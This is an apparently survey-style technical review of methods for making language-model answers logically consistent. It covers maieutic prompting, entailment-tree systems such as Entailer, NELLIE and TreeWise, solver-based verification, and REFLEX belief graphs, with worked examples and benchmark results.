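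2. The model judges each explanation. It says whether the explanation is true and, separately, whether its negation is true. One way to form the negation is to put "It is wrong to say that" in front. If the two answers are opposite, the explanation is logically integral, and that branch ends.
3. The model explains the explanations that failed. For each one, it writes one reason why it is true and one reason why it is false, and judges these in the same way.
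4. The method prunes the tree. After the second level it removes every branch that has not reached a logically integral statement.

The tree has at most 18 explanations, with six at the first level and, if all six fail the test, twelve at the second. Stopping at integral explanations limits this number, which would otherwise grow exponentially with each level. The pseudocode in the appendix of the paper by Jung and colleagues does the opposite and expands the integral explanations. This looks like a mistake, because the main text stops at them and Welleck, one of the paper's authors, gives the same rule in the talk *Maeutic Prompting* (2022).

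One example in the paper starts from the statement that someone who travels west far enough from the west coast will reach the east coast. For "true", the model wrote that the Earth is round and that traveling in any direction eventually leads back to the start. This explanation was logically integral, so the branch ended there. For "false", the model wrote that you cannot reach the east coast by going west. It did not give this explanation and its negation opposite truth values, so it then had to explain why the explanation would be true and why it would be false. Only one of these two new explanations was integral, and the method pruned the other from the tree.

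Giving the model the answer before it explains makes it cover a possibility it might otherwise have left out, and tends to produce more specific explanations. When a model chooses its own answer, it often writes a bland explanation that would fit either one.

A false statement can pass the integrity test, because the test only checks whether the model answers consistently about it. A model with a firm false belief will usually affirm it and deny its negation, and the method then stops testing it. The test can also reject a good explanation if the model misreads the negation, which recent models still sometimes do.

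### Weighing the explanations

Each explanation at the end of a branch gets a belief weight, which measures how clearly the model prefers it to its negation:

w_E = (p(T|E) − p(T|¬E)) / (p(T|E) + p(T|¬E))

Here p(T|E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about explanation E, and p(T|¬E) is the same probability for the negation of E. If these are 0.95 and 0.05, the weight is 0.90. If they are 0.60 and 0.30, it is 0.33. The formula gives a negative number when the model is more likely to answer "true" for the negation than for E. The solver then gets the clause "E is false", presumably weighted by the absolute value of that number.

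The weight depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An explanation that the model accepts with probability 0.51 gets a weight of 0.96 if the probability for its negation is 0.01. So the weight can be close to its maximum even when the model was almost undecided about the explanation itself.

In maieutic prompting, the final answer on the target statement depends only on the explanations. Unlike BeliefBank, the method gives no weight to the model's direct answer about that statement, so the final answer can contradict the direct one however high the model's confidence in it.

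The solver also needs to know how each explanation bears on the statement above it. If the model wrote E to explain why Q is true, the tree contains the link "if E is true, then Q is true". If it wrote E to explain why Q is false, the link is "if E is true, then Q is false". In the basic version of the method, each link has a consistency weight:

w_E,Q,A = p(E|Q,A) / (p(E|Q,A) + p(E|Q,¬A))

Here p(E|Q,A) is the probability that the model would write explanation E given statement Q and answer A, and ¬A is the opposite answer. If an explanation is four times as likely to follow "false" as "true", its link to "false" has a weight of 0.8.

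The solver then labels the target statement and every explanation true or false. If it labels an explanation false, the links that start from that explanation have no effect. This makes sense, because a bad argument for a statement isn't evidence that the statement is false.

### A worked example

Jung and colleagues illustrate the links with the statement that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. The explanation for "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. Suppose the model also explained "true" by writing that Kirk fights alongside Luke Skywalker. This second explanation and the following numbers are invented.

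| Clause | Basis for the weight | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk is a character in Star Trek | "True" has probability 0.95 for the claim, 0.05 for its negation | 0.90 |
| Kirk fights alongside Skywalker | "True" has probability 0.60 for the claim, 0.30 for its negation | 0.33 |
| If Kirk is in Star Trek, he is not part of Star Wars | The explanation is 4 times as likely after "false" as after "true" | 0.80 |
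| If Kirk fights alongside Skywalker, he is part of Star Wars | The explanation is 1.5 times as likely after "true" as after "false" | 0.60 |

Both explanations are logically integral, so the tree ends at the first level. The solver compares these assignments:

| In Star Trek | With Skywalker | Part of Star Wars | Violated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.33 |
| true | true | false | 0.60 |
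| true | true | true | 0.80 |
| false | true | true | 0.90 |
| true | false | true | 1.13 |
| false | false | true or false | 1.23 |
| false | true | false | 1.50 |

The best assignment makes both the Skywalker claim and the target statement false. An assignment that made the target true would have to violate either the Star Trek claim, which has a weight of 0.90, or its link to the target, which has a weight of 0.80. Each argument is therefore as strong as its weaker part, which is 0.80 for "false" and 0.33 for "true".

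When several arguments support the same answer, their strengths add up. If the model had written three explanations as weak as the Skywalker one, the penalty for rejecting them all would be about 1.0, which is more than 0.80, so the solver would have chosen the answer that Captain Kirk is in Star Wars. The solver would count the three explanations separately even if they all restated one mistake, just as the BeliefBank solver counted seven weak rules about the rat.

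### Letting an NLI model judge the links

A link gets a consistency weight of 0.5 even when its explanation is equally likely after "true" and "false" and so gives no evidence about which answer is right. If the explanation fits the opposite answer better, the weight drops below 0.5, but the link still supports the answer that the explanation fits less well. Belief weights had a similar problem in the first version of the paper, where an explanation got 0.5 if the model rated it and its negation equally likely. The final formula for belief weights gives such an explanation zero, but the formula for links stayed the same.

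One link in the travel example is wrong. The model had to explain why "you cannot reach the east coast by going west" is true and why it is false. Its two explanations were that you can get there by traveling around the world and that a straight path eventually takes you to the other side. Both count against the statement, although the model wrote one of them to support it. That explanation was logically integral and survived the pruning, so the method would count it as evidence for the statement.

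The basic version also compares an explanation only with the statement directly above it, so it misses conflicts between branches. For their main experiments, Jung and colleagues replaced these links with the judgments of an NLI model, a version of RoBERTa that scored 90.2% on the benchmark it was trained for. The model compares every ordered pair of statements in the tree, and a full tree has 342 such pairs. If it finds that one statement entails another, the solver gets the clause "if the first is true, so is the second". If it finds a contradiction, the clause is "if the first is true, the second is false". Neutral pairs add no clause. Each of these clauses has a weight of 1. Using the NLI model's probabilities as weights, as ConCoRD does, worked less well.

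No single belief can weigh more than 1, so the solver usually can't increase the total weight by breaking a link to save one belief. It drops the belief instead, even if the link is the real mistake. This seems to have happened in the paper's example about war. One explanation for why war cannot have a tie was that for one side to win, the other must lose. GPT-3 correctly labeled this true, but it doesn't rule out a war that neither side wins. GPT-3 also labeled as true that many wars ended with no declared victor and that the Korean War ended in a draw. The solver reached the correct answer, that war can have a tie, but it marked the true statement about winning and losing as false.

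### Results with GPT-3

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three sets of true-or-false questions. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 contain common-sense statements that their creators wrote to mislead a language model. CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things, as in "Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick". All the prompting methods used the same six examples and the same model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-001. Except in the last column, the table shows the percentage of development questions answered correctly.

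| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK | CREAK contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Self-consistency (majority voting) | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Generated knowledge prompting | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 | 77.4 |
| T5-11B, trained on the task | 77.2 | 68.5 | 89.5 | 75.2 |

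The best of the other prompting methods on Com2Sense and CREAK was generated knowledge prompting, which has the model write relevant facts before it answers. On CSQA 2.0, it was majority voting. Maieutic prompting beat the best other method on each dataset by 9 to 11 points. The abstract's claim of "up to 20% better accuracy" holds only against weaker methods, such as chain of thought on CREAK.

The researchers chose the method's settings using the same development questions, which could have inflated its scores. However, the method did about as well on separate test questions, with 75.0% on Com2Sense, 68.3% on CSQA 2.0 and 85.3% on CREAK. They did not run the other prompting methods on the test questions, so the size of its lead there is unknown.

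Some of the questions come in pairs of similar statements with opposite answers, such as "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". On Com2Sense, maieutic prompting got both members of a pair right 68.7% of the time. Its accuracy on single statements was 75.0%, so it would have got only about 56% of pairs right if its answers within a pair had been independent. The best trained model with a reported score, UnifiedQA-3B, got 71.3% of single statements and 51.3% of pairs right, almost exactly what independence would give. So maieutic prompting seems to have judged the two statements in relation to each other, although it built a separate tree for each.

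Jung and colleagues write that maieutic prompting's lead widens substantially on contrast-set questions. This is true against trained models. T5-11B was 4 points ahead of maieutic prompting on the ordinary CREAK questions but 2 points behind on the contrast set. The lead over generated knowledge prompting did not widen. It was 9.8 points on the ordinary questions and 9.2 on the contrast set.

Changing or reordering the examples in the prompt made little difference. Maieutic prompting averaged 72.3% on Com2Sense over three different sets of examples and 71.7% over five orderings of the same examples. The other methods scored about ten points or more lower.

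The gain was much smaller on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. Jung and colleagues report 60.7% accuracy for maieutic prompting and 58.2% for chain of thought.

### Where the gain came from

The paper tests several reduced versions of the method on Com2Sense. When the model had to explain without being given an answer, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.4%. When the basic consistency weights replaced the NLI model, it fell to 65.6%. The full method led the best competing method by nearly 11 points and the version without the NLI model led by about 4, so almost two-thirds of the lead depended on the NLI model.

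None of the other prompting methods used an NLI model. Jung and colleagues call their method fully unsupervised, and it needs no labeled examples of the task beyond the six in the prompt, but the NLI model was trained on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had labeled. Some of the improvement therefore came from knowledge outside the language model, as in ConCoRD.

The second level of the tree also seems to matter a lot. With only one level, accuracy was 61.3%, so explaining both answers and running the solver did no better than chain of thought. The researchers take the results as evidence for deeper questioning, but their experiments make it hard to separate the effect of depth from that of size. The next table gives the accuracy for each tree they tried and the largest number of explanations it could contain. These maximums assume that every explanation below the first level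 leads to at most one more for each answer, as in the main experiments.

| Levels | First-level explanations per answer | Maximum explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 62.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 72.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 72.4 |

The two trees with at most six explanations had almost the same accuracy, although one had a single level and the other had two. Accuracy then rose with tree size up to 18 explanations and leveled off. The paper doesn't test a single level with nine explanations for each answer, which would have shown whether the second level adds anything that more first-level explanations would not.

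Tree size cannot fully explain maieutic prompting's advantage either. When Jung and colleagues gave majority voting and generated knowledge prompting 20 explanations each, more than the largest tree in the main experiments, both stayed below 62%. Maieutic prompting still scored 67.2% when the model always wrote its most probable explanation, which removes most of the variety.

A single level may also do badly because of pruning. Without a second level, pruning removes every explanation that fails the integrity test, which could leave few or no explanations for deciding between the answers to some questions. With a second level, those branches can still reach a statement on which the model is consistent.

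The researchers attribute the leveling off to explanations that drift off topic in deeper trees and overlap more in wider ones. Overlap could skew the result as well as waste computation, because the solver treats repeated arguments as independent. Trees with 18 or more explanations differ in score by only one point, which is probably too little to rank them.

Counting explanations also understates how much computation the method needs. The model has to judge both each explanation and its negation, so a full tree takes up to 54 queries (18 to write the explanations and 36 to judge them), not counting the NLI comparisons.

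### What may carry over to newer models

These results are from 2022 and an old model, text-davinci-001. By itself, the model was right only 54% to 60% of the time on questions where guessing would give about 50%, so there were many errors to correct. A current model would get far more of these questions right without help, so maieutic prompting's gain of 9 to 11 points over other prompting methods is a poor predictor of how much it would help a current model.

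However, recent models still give inconsistent answers, which the method could try to resolve. Whether resolving them with a maieutic tree would improve the answers depends on how often the model's explanations are right when its direct answer is wrong. A stronger model may write better explanations, but it may also write more convincing ones for the wrong answer, since the method always prompts it to explain both.

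Some later methods reuse parts of maieutic prompting. Hou and colleagues also have the model write claims that support or contradict a statement, but they treat the model's confidences as noisy evidence instead of using them directly as weights. Orvalho and colleagues had recent models formulate scheduling and selection problems for the same MaxSAT solver, and in some cases more than 80% of the solutions were valid and optimal. This suggests that newer models can often state explicit constraints correctly, but the experiment didn't test whether they can judge the truth of their own explanations.

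The method is also limited to judging one true-or-false statement at a time. Jung and colleagues suggest handling multiple-choice questions by turning each option into a statement and comparing the total weight that the solver can satisfy for each. They also suggest using explanations from one question as evidence for another. BeliefBank's results give some reason to expect this to help, since most of its gain in F1 came as it accumulated answers to more questions.

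### True explanations behind wrong answers

Six researchers rated the explanations that the solver had marked as true for 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, half of which the method had answered correctly. The first version of the paper by Jung and colleagues reports that the raters judged all of these explanations factual for 65% of the questions answered correctly and 43% of those answered incorrectly. A set of true explanations is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right.

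The raters also judged whether the explanations were helpful. They found all the explanations helpful in 65% of cases where the answer was right and 23% where it was wrong. One version of the paper defines "helpful" as leading to the correct answer and the other defines it as leading to either answer, so the meaning of the 23% figure is unclear.

The researchers found that many of the wrongly answered questions had no clear-cut answer. One was whether the top division in football almost always contains the same clubs. The official answer is "true", but the method chose "false" on the grounds that many teams move between divisions each year. Both answers are defensible, depending on what "almost always the same" means, so disagreements like this may be due more to the question than to the method.

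But true explanations can also lead to a wrong answer to a clear question. GPT-3 rejected the statement that smoke is not the source of fire, explaining that smoke is a result of fire. That explanation is true and supports the statement, so the model went wrong in inferring the answer from the explanation. The integrity test cannot catch such an error because it checks only whether the model is consistent about the explanation.

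### Links that the model never confirmed

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner and colleagues object that maieutic prompting never checks whether the model accepts these steps. The model might agree that Captain Kirk is in Star Trek but deny, if asked, that this keeps him out of Star Wars. The solver would still use the link, so the finished tree could contain reasoning that the model would reject.

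The basic version of the method has an indirect check. If a model is much more likely to write an explanation after "false" than after "true", it probably associates that explanation with "false". But associating an explanation with an answer differs from accepting the inference between them, as the travel example shows. The main version uses an NLI model to classify the relations between statements. This gives better answers, but the links then come from the NLI model instead of the model being tested.

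If the method is meant to improve accuracy, a link needs to be correct whether or not the language model agrees with it, so an outside judge that is right more often is an advantage. The rise from 65.6% to 72.5% supports using one. The objection is much stronger if the method is meant to show how an answer follows from the model's own beliefs, because some of the reasoning isn't the model's own.

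Kassner and colleagues also point out that the method does not support conjunction, meaning it can't state that several claims together entail another. Each link runs from a single explanation. For example, being a character in Star Trek rules Kirk out of Star Wars only if the two stories don't share characters. That second premise never appears in the tree, so the language model can't confirm or reject it, and the NLI model has to assume it. Multi-step questions depend on more such premises, which may be one reason for the small gain on StrategyQA.

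*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) addresses both problems. Its model writes a set of premises intended to entail an answer together, then scores how strongly it believes each premise and, separately, whether the answer follows from them.

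## Entailment trees: proving an answer from premises the model accepts

An entailment tree is a proof written in ordinary sentences. The conclusion is at the top, and the premises below each statement should together entail it. For example, "a suit of armor conducts electricity" follows from "a suit of armor is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity".

The conclusion follows only from both premises together, so a maieutic tree can't represent this argument, because each of its links runs from a single explanation. A maieutic tree also includes explanations for both "true" and "false", while an entailment tree only supports its conclusion, so comparing two answers requires an entailment tree for each.

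### EntailmentBank

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen et al., 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees that prove the correct answers to grade-school science questions. For example, one step combines the rule that reflective objects reflect light with the fact that a mirror is a reflective object.

Three trained students spent about 600 hours writing the trees, which average 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps each. The students tried to include everything a young child would need to know, and they counted a step as valid if "a person would typically infer" the conclusion, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

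The team then trained T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, to write such trees. When the researchers supplied exactly the facts it needed, 35.3% of its trees fully matched the reference tree. The share fell to 25.6% when they mixed in irrelevant facts, and to 2.9% when the system had to find the facts in a large collection. Exact matching is too strict because the same facts can often form more than one valid tree. When people judged 50 trees from the easiest version of the task, they accepted 58%.

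### How Entailer builds a proof

Dalvi and colleagues supplied the facts from outside in their main experiments. Entailer instead writes its own premises and checks whether the model believes them. Tafjord and colleagues trained a single T5-11B model to do three things:

- write premises that might entail a given statement
- score from 0 to 1 whether a statement is true (the direct score)
- score from 0 to 1 whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true (the entailment score)

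For "a paperclip is made of metal", the model wrote the premises "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". It gave the first premise a score of 0.995 and the inference a score of 0.998.

To answer a multiple-choice question, Entailer turns each option into a statement and tries to prove it:

1. The model writes several sets of premises for the statement, six in the best-performing version.
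2. It scores each premise and each inference. Entailer discards any set in which one of these scores is below 0.5.
3. Entailer keeps the set with the highest proof score, which is the product of the premise scores and the entailment score.
4. It repeats the process on each premise, usually with one set of premises instead of six, down to a maximum of three levels.
5. It chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof.

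### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a suit of armor conducts electricity" is a premise in a larger proof and has a direct score of 0.70. The model gives 0.95 to "a suit of armor is made of metal", 0.90 to "metals conduct electricity" and 0.98 to the inference. The proof score is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838

Entailer gives each premise the higher of its direct score and its proof score. It therefore keeps this proof, and the statement about armor now contributes 0.838 to the larger proof instead of 0.70.

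Entailer also tries to prove the two new premises. If it finds a proof of "metals conduct electricity" that scores 0.922, that premise's score rises from 0.90 to 0.922, and the score of the statement about armor rises to 0.858. If the best proof of "a suit of armor is made of metal" scores only 0.91, Entailer discards it and stops growing the tree at that premise, because the model's direct confidence in the premise is already higher.

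The statement at the top of the tree is an exception. Entailer always gives it a proof, even if its direct score is higher than the proof's score, so that every answer comes with an explanation.

### Long proofs and weak steps

Each additional premise or inference multiplies the score by a number that is almost always below 1. If every premise and inference scores 0.95, a proof with one inference and two premises scores 0.86. A proof with three inferences and four premises at the bottom scores 0.70, and one with seven inferences and eight premises scores 0.46.

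Some penalty is reasonable, because a longer proof has more parts that could be wrong. If the scores were calibrated and the errors independent, the product would be the probability that every part of the proof is right. But a statement can be true even if a particular proof of it fails. The product can therefore be higher for a wrong answer with a short proof than for a correct answer that needs several steps.

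Entailer also has a bias in the other direction. It keeps the best of several proofs and the higher of two scores for each premise, so it tends to select overestimates.

Later systems combine the scores differently. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) uses the score of the weakest step. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) found that multiplying the scores penalized complex answers, so it compares answers by averaging the scores of the statements at the bottom of each tree. The table applies each rule to two invented sets of seven scores.

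| Scores | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Six of 0.99, one of 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

A step that the model rates as probably wrong barely lowers the average, a weakness Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge. Taking the lowest score avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish a proof with one doubtful step from a proof with seven.

### Why false statements also get proofs

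A model that has learned to write premises will also write them for false statements. An early version of Entailer argued that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false.

EntailmentBank contains only proofs of correct answers, so it has no bad proofs for a model to learn from. To get bad proofs, Tafjord and colleagues had the early version try to prove the three wrong answers to each of 1,313 training questions. Valid reasoning from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, so almost every one of these proofs had to contain a mistake.

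Crowdworkers then judged 3,673 of the proofs, labeling whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. In the rabbit proof, the inference would be labeled valid despite the false premise. After dropping items without a majority label, the researchers had labels for 7,013 premises and 3,391 inferences, which they used to train Entailer to produce the two kinds of score. Some of Entailer's "beliefs" about science therefore come directly from the crowdworkers' judgments.

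### Accuracy and the quality of the proofs

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that usually require combining facts, and QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. They did not train it on either set. Choosing the option with the highest direct score was 75.2% accurate on OpenBookQA and 74.1% on QuaRTz. Choosing by proof was 75.2% and 75.4% accurate. The differences are not statistically significant, so the proofs provided explanations but did not make the answers noticeably more accurate.

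Deeper proofs didn't help much either, although about two-thirds of Entailer's OBQA proofs had more than one level. Proofs up to three levels deep took about six minutes per question, compared with 80 seconds for a single level.

Proofs seem to help most when they replace an uncertain statement with premises in which the model is confident. Entailer was uncertain whether a suit of armor conducts electricity but confident in both premises of the proof. It was already confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system, and breaking this into claims about which planet has the greatest mass did not make the question easier.

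Six people compared Entailer's single-level proofs with explanations by Macaw for 100 OBQA questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct. But all the proofs were for correct answers, so these figures don't measure how convincing Entailer's proofs of wrong answers are.

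In 51 of the 500 OBQA questions, Entailer chose a wrong answer although the direct answer was right. The researchers attributed 33% of these errors to a false belief, 47% to bad reasoning and the rest to a flawed question. The most common reasoning fault was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion. Such a proof can score well because the model accepts the same claim twice. Other proofs reversed an inference. For example, Entailer concluded that cooking requires a fire from the premises that cooking requires heat and that fire can provide heat.

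### Contradictory beliefs remain

Entailer selects the answer with the best support, but it doesn't repair contradictions among the model's beliefs. It scores each proof separately. One answer could rely on the belief that all metals are magnetic, and another on the belief that copper is a nonmagnetic metal. Entailer would choose the higher-scoring proof without checking whether the two conflict, and both beliefs would remain available for the next question.

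Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may accept contradictory statements and that Entailer does not handle this. REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality*, uses Entailer as its base model and adds a step to repair these contradictions.

### TeachMe: letting users correct the premises

Entailer's proofs list their premises, so a user can point out a wrong one. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) built TeachMe, which stores such corrections and uses them to answer later questions.

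In one example, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then answers that a magnet can attract copper, which the user also rejects. When the user later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the correction and answers correctly.

For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored facts that share words with it. It gives the facts to the model as context and also tries proofs that start with each one. The model still scores these proofs as before, so it can reject a proof that uses a correct fact.

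To test TeachMe on a large scale, the researchers simulated a user. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, they stored the key fact from the dataset's explanation. They then tested TeachMe on new questions.

| Method | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| TeachMe before teaching | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| TeachMe after teaching | 77.0 | 75.9 |

The new questions often depended on the same facts as the training questions. The researchers reshuffled QuaRTz to create this overlap, so the gains would probably be smaller on unrelated questions.

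In a smaller experiment, eight people each corrected TeachMe on five questions. Its average accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for TeachMe. Across all eight users, 41 wrong answers became right and 7 right answers became wrong.

Retrieval was the main problem. In 54% of the failures the researchers examined from the simulated experiment, the memory contained the right fact but the search did not find it. TeachMe also has no way to resolve conflicts between stored facts, which could arise when users disagree or one user is inconsistent. BeliefBank's solver addresses a similar problem, and the researchers suggest adding something like it.

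### NELLIE: requiring premises from a trusted source

Entailer stops extending a proof once the model has high confidence in the premises, even if they are false. NELLIE continues until its premises follow from a collection of human-written facts. Its main tests use WorldTree, which has about 9,000 science facts. NELLIE can also use information given in the question.

This makes the search much harder, because many good proofs use facts that aren't in the collection. Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen ways to break down a statement, while NELLIE may need hundreds or thousands. To improve its chances, NELLIE starts some proofs with a fact from the collection and has the model write only the missing premise. For others, the model follows common patterns in WorldTree, such as "X is a kind of Y".

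NELLIE answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly with a 3-billion-parameter model. Entailer scored 48.7% with a model of the same size and 73.2% with its usual 11-billion-parameter model. Trusted facts therefore made up for most of the difference in model size. The smaller version of Entailer did better with proofs of one level (64.9%) than with proofs of up to three, so deeper proofs can hurt when the model judges its own premises poorly.

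However, true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. A common mistake was to assume that every member of a group has the group's usual properties, as in "penguins are birds, birds can fly, so penguins can fly". The premise "birds can fly" is true of most birds, and a person would accept it in many other proofs. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proofs of correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had a step that lacked a premise.

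### Checking whether the premises are enough

Newer models write premises fluently, but the premises often don't support the conclusion. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) judged about 1,000 sets of premises written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Only 27% were sufficient, and 49% included at least one irrelevant premise. The sample deliberately included arguments for wrong answers, so some were bound to fail, but many arguments for correct answers failed too.

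People also disagree about what counts as sufficient. In Entailer's crowdsourced data, annotators gave the same label 70% of the time. The 2024 team used a detailed rubric with more than 30 conditions and agreed 79% of the time.

The team had GPT-4 apply this rubric to thousands of examples and trained smaller models on its judgments. They then used these models to check inferences in TreeWise, a successor to NELLIE. The next table compares the systems on the EntailmentBank questions.

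| System | Language model | Source of premises | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer | T5-11B | Model's beliefs | 73.2 |
| NELLIE | T5-3B | WorldTree | 71.4 |
| TreeWise, ordinary checkers | ChatGPT | WorldTree | 72.8 |
| TreeWise, newly trained checkers | ChatGPT | WorldTree | 79.2 |

The new checkers raised accuracy by 6.4 points, using the same facts and the same model to write premises. Judging inferences better can therefore improve answers as well as explanations.

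A language model may accept a weak inference because it already knows the conclusion is true. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) removed some of the facts from EntailmentBank proofs and asked models whether the rest still entailed the conclusion. GPT-4o recognized 97.4% of the complete sets as sufficient but only 34.4% of the incomplete sets as insufficient. An NLI model was more balanced, at 87.1% for complete sets and 79.4% for incomplete ones.

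Some of GPT-4o's mistakes may be harmless, because EntailmentBank's proofs include very obvious facts, such as that a hemisphere of the Earth is a place, and most people would accept a proof without them. But if a model's entailment score partly reflects its belief in the conclusion, a weak proof of something it already believes can score almost as well as a strong one.

### Reusing a model's own facts

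Entailer writes new premises for every question. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write facts that supported the correct answers to a set of training questions (*From Models to Microtheories*, 2024). They removed duplicates and kept the most useful facts as a "microtheory", a short list of a model's main beliefs about a topic.

When TreeWise could use all 20,561 of GPT-4's facts as well as Wikipedia, its accuracy on science questions rose from 69.2% to 78%. With a selection of 1,000 facts, accuracy was 73%. The share of correct answers that TreeWise could fully prove rose from 84% to 92% with all the facts. However, these proofs are weaker than NELLIE's, because some of their premises are GPT-4's statements instead of facts from a trusted source. GPT-4 was also given the answers to the training questions and generated facts to support them.

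### Replacing the entailment score with a solver

Some recent systems translate the argument into formal logic so a solver can check the inferences. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model's step-by-step reasoning. Suppose a model reasons that Charlie was born in 2005 and is therefore at most 18 in 2023. The solver finds that the second statement doesn't follow from the first alone. The model then supplies the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the solver checks the step again.

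The researchers tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax-law questions (SARA).

| Test | Reasoning that passed | Accuracy when it passed | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

Answers were correct more often when the reasoning passed, but most of it didn't. The advantage was small on BioASQ. Some of the advantage may arise because easier questions lead to reasoning that is easier to translate. When the model couldn't add missing premises, at most 3.3% of its reasoning passed on any of the tests, so nearly all the successes depended on premises the model supplied afterwards. The solver can't check whether those premises are true, and the researchers use a language model to judge them.

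Current models rarely have trouble producing the structure of a proof. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a model lists its claims and the premises or earlier claims that support each one. A program then checks that every support exists and that no claim depends on itself. The model failed to produce a valid structure, even after one chance to fix it, in only 2 of 4,085 runs. This check does not test whether the claims follow from their supports, and later stages of the system can still change the answer.

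The translation into logic can also be wrong, in which case the solver may accept an argument the model never made. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks whether a formula has the same meaning as the original sentence, allowing for more than one reading if the sentence is ambiguous. Every answer was correct on the problems whose translations passed this check. Models repaired 4.8% of the bad translations without feedback, 22.8% with feedback, and 62.6% with both feedback and the closest acceptable reading.

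## Belief graphs: repairing contradictions across competing answers

Entailer scores each answer's proof separately. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues built on top of Entailer, joins the proofs for all the answers into one network called a belief graph. REFLEX then uses a MaxSAT solver to select which beliefs to reverse and which inferences to reject, and takes its answer from the repaired graph.

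The solver works as in BeliefBank, except that the model writes the rules itself and scores how strongly it accepts each one.

### Building the graph

For a multiple-choice question, REFLEX builds the graph in these steps:

1. It turns each option into a statement. "Which animal gives live birth? (A) giraffe (B) spider" becomes "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. It asks the model whether each statement is true and records the answer and the confidence.
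3. It writes the negation of each statement, such as "spiders do not give live birth", and asks the model about that too. An "exactly one" link between the two means that one should be true and the other false.
4. The model writes premises that might together entail the statement and scores the inference. This gives a rule, such as "if mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal, then giraffes give live birth".
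5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the premises and negations, down to a depth of five.
6. It adds a multiple-choice rule. At least one answer must be true, which is a hard constraint, and accepting two answers carries a penalty.

Because REFLEX also looks for premises that support the negations, the graph contains arguments for and against each answer. It also keeps premises that the model rejects. Entailer would discard a proof with such a premise, but in REFLEX the solver may later mark the premise as true.

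REFLEX ignores an "exactly one" link if the model's scores for the two statements are within 0.3 of each other, because the researchers take close scores as a sign of uncertainty. But two high scores can also be close, so REFLEX would seem to miss the contradiction when a model firmly accepts both a statement and its negation.

### Choosing which beliefs to change

As in BeliefBank, the solver minimizes the total confidence in the reversed beliefs plus the weight of the broken rules. These confidences and weights are rescaled model scores, except for the fixed weights of the "exactly one" links and the multiple-choice rule.

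In the paper's giraffe example, the model accepted both answers and was more confident in the wrong one. It also accepted that spiders do not give live birth. The costs below are invented. Suppose also that the model's only argument for the spider answer is that spiders are rodents and rodents give live birth, and that the model rejects the first of these claims. The argument then has no effect.

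| Belief or rule | Cost of reversing or breaking it |
|---|---|
| Giraffes give live birth | 0.80 |
| Spiders give live birth | 0.95 |
| Spiders do not give live birth | 0.60 |
| If mammals give live birth and giraffes are mammals, giraffes give live birth | 0.90 |
| Exactly one of the two spider statements is true | 1.00 |
| No more than one answer is true | 1.00 |

The model holds both premises about mammals at more than 0.95, so reversing either would cost more than breaking the rule. That leaves these main options:

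| Beliefs the solver rejects | Reversed beliefs | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders give live birth | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Spiders do not give live birth | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Giraffes give live birth; spiders do not give live birth | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Giraffes give live birth | 0.80 | 1.90 | 2.70 |

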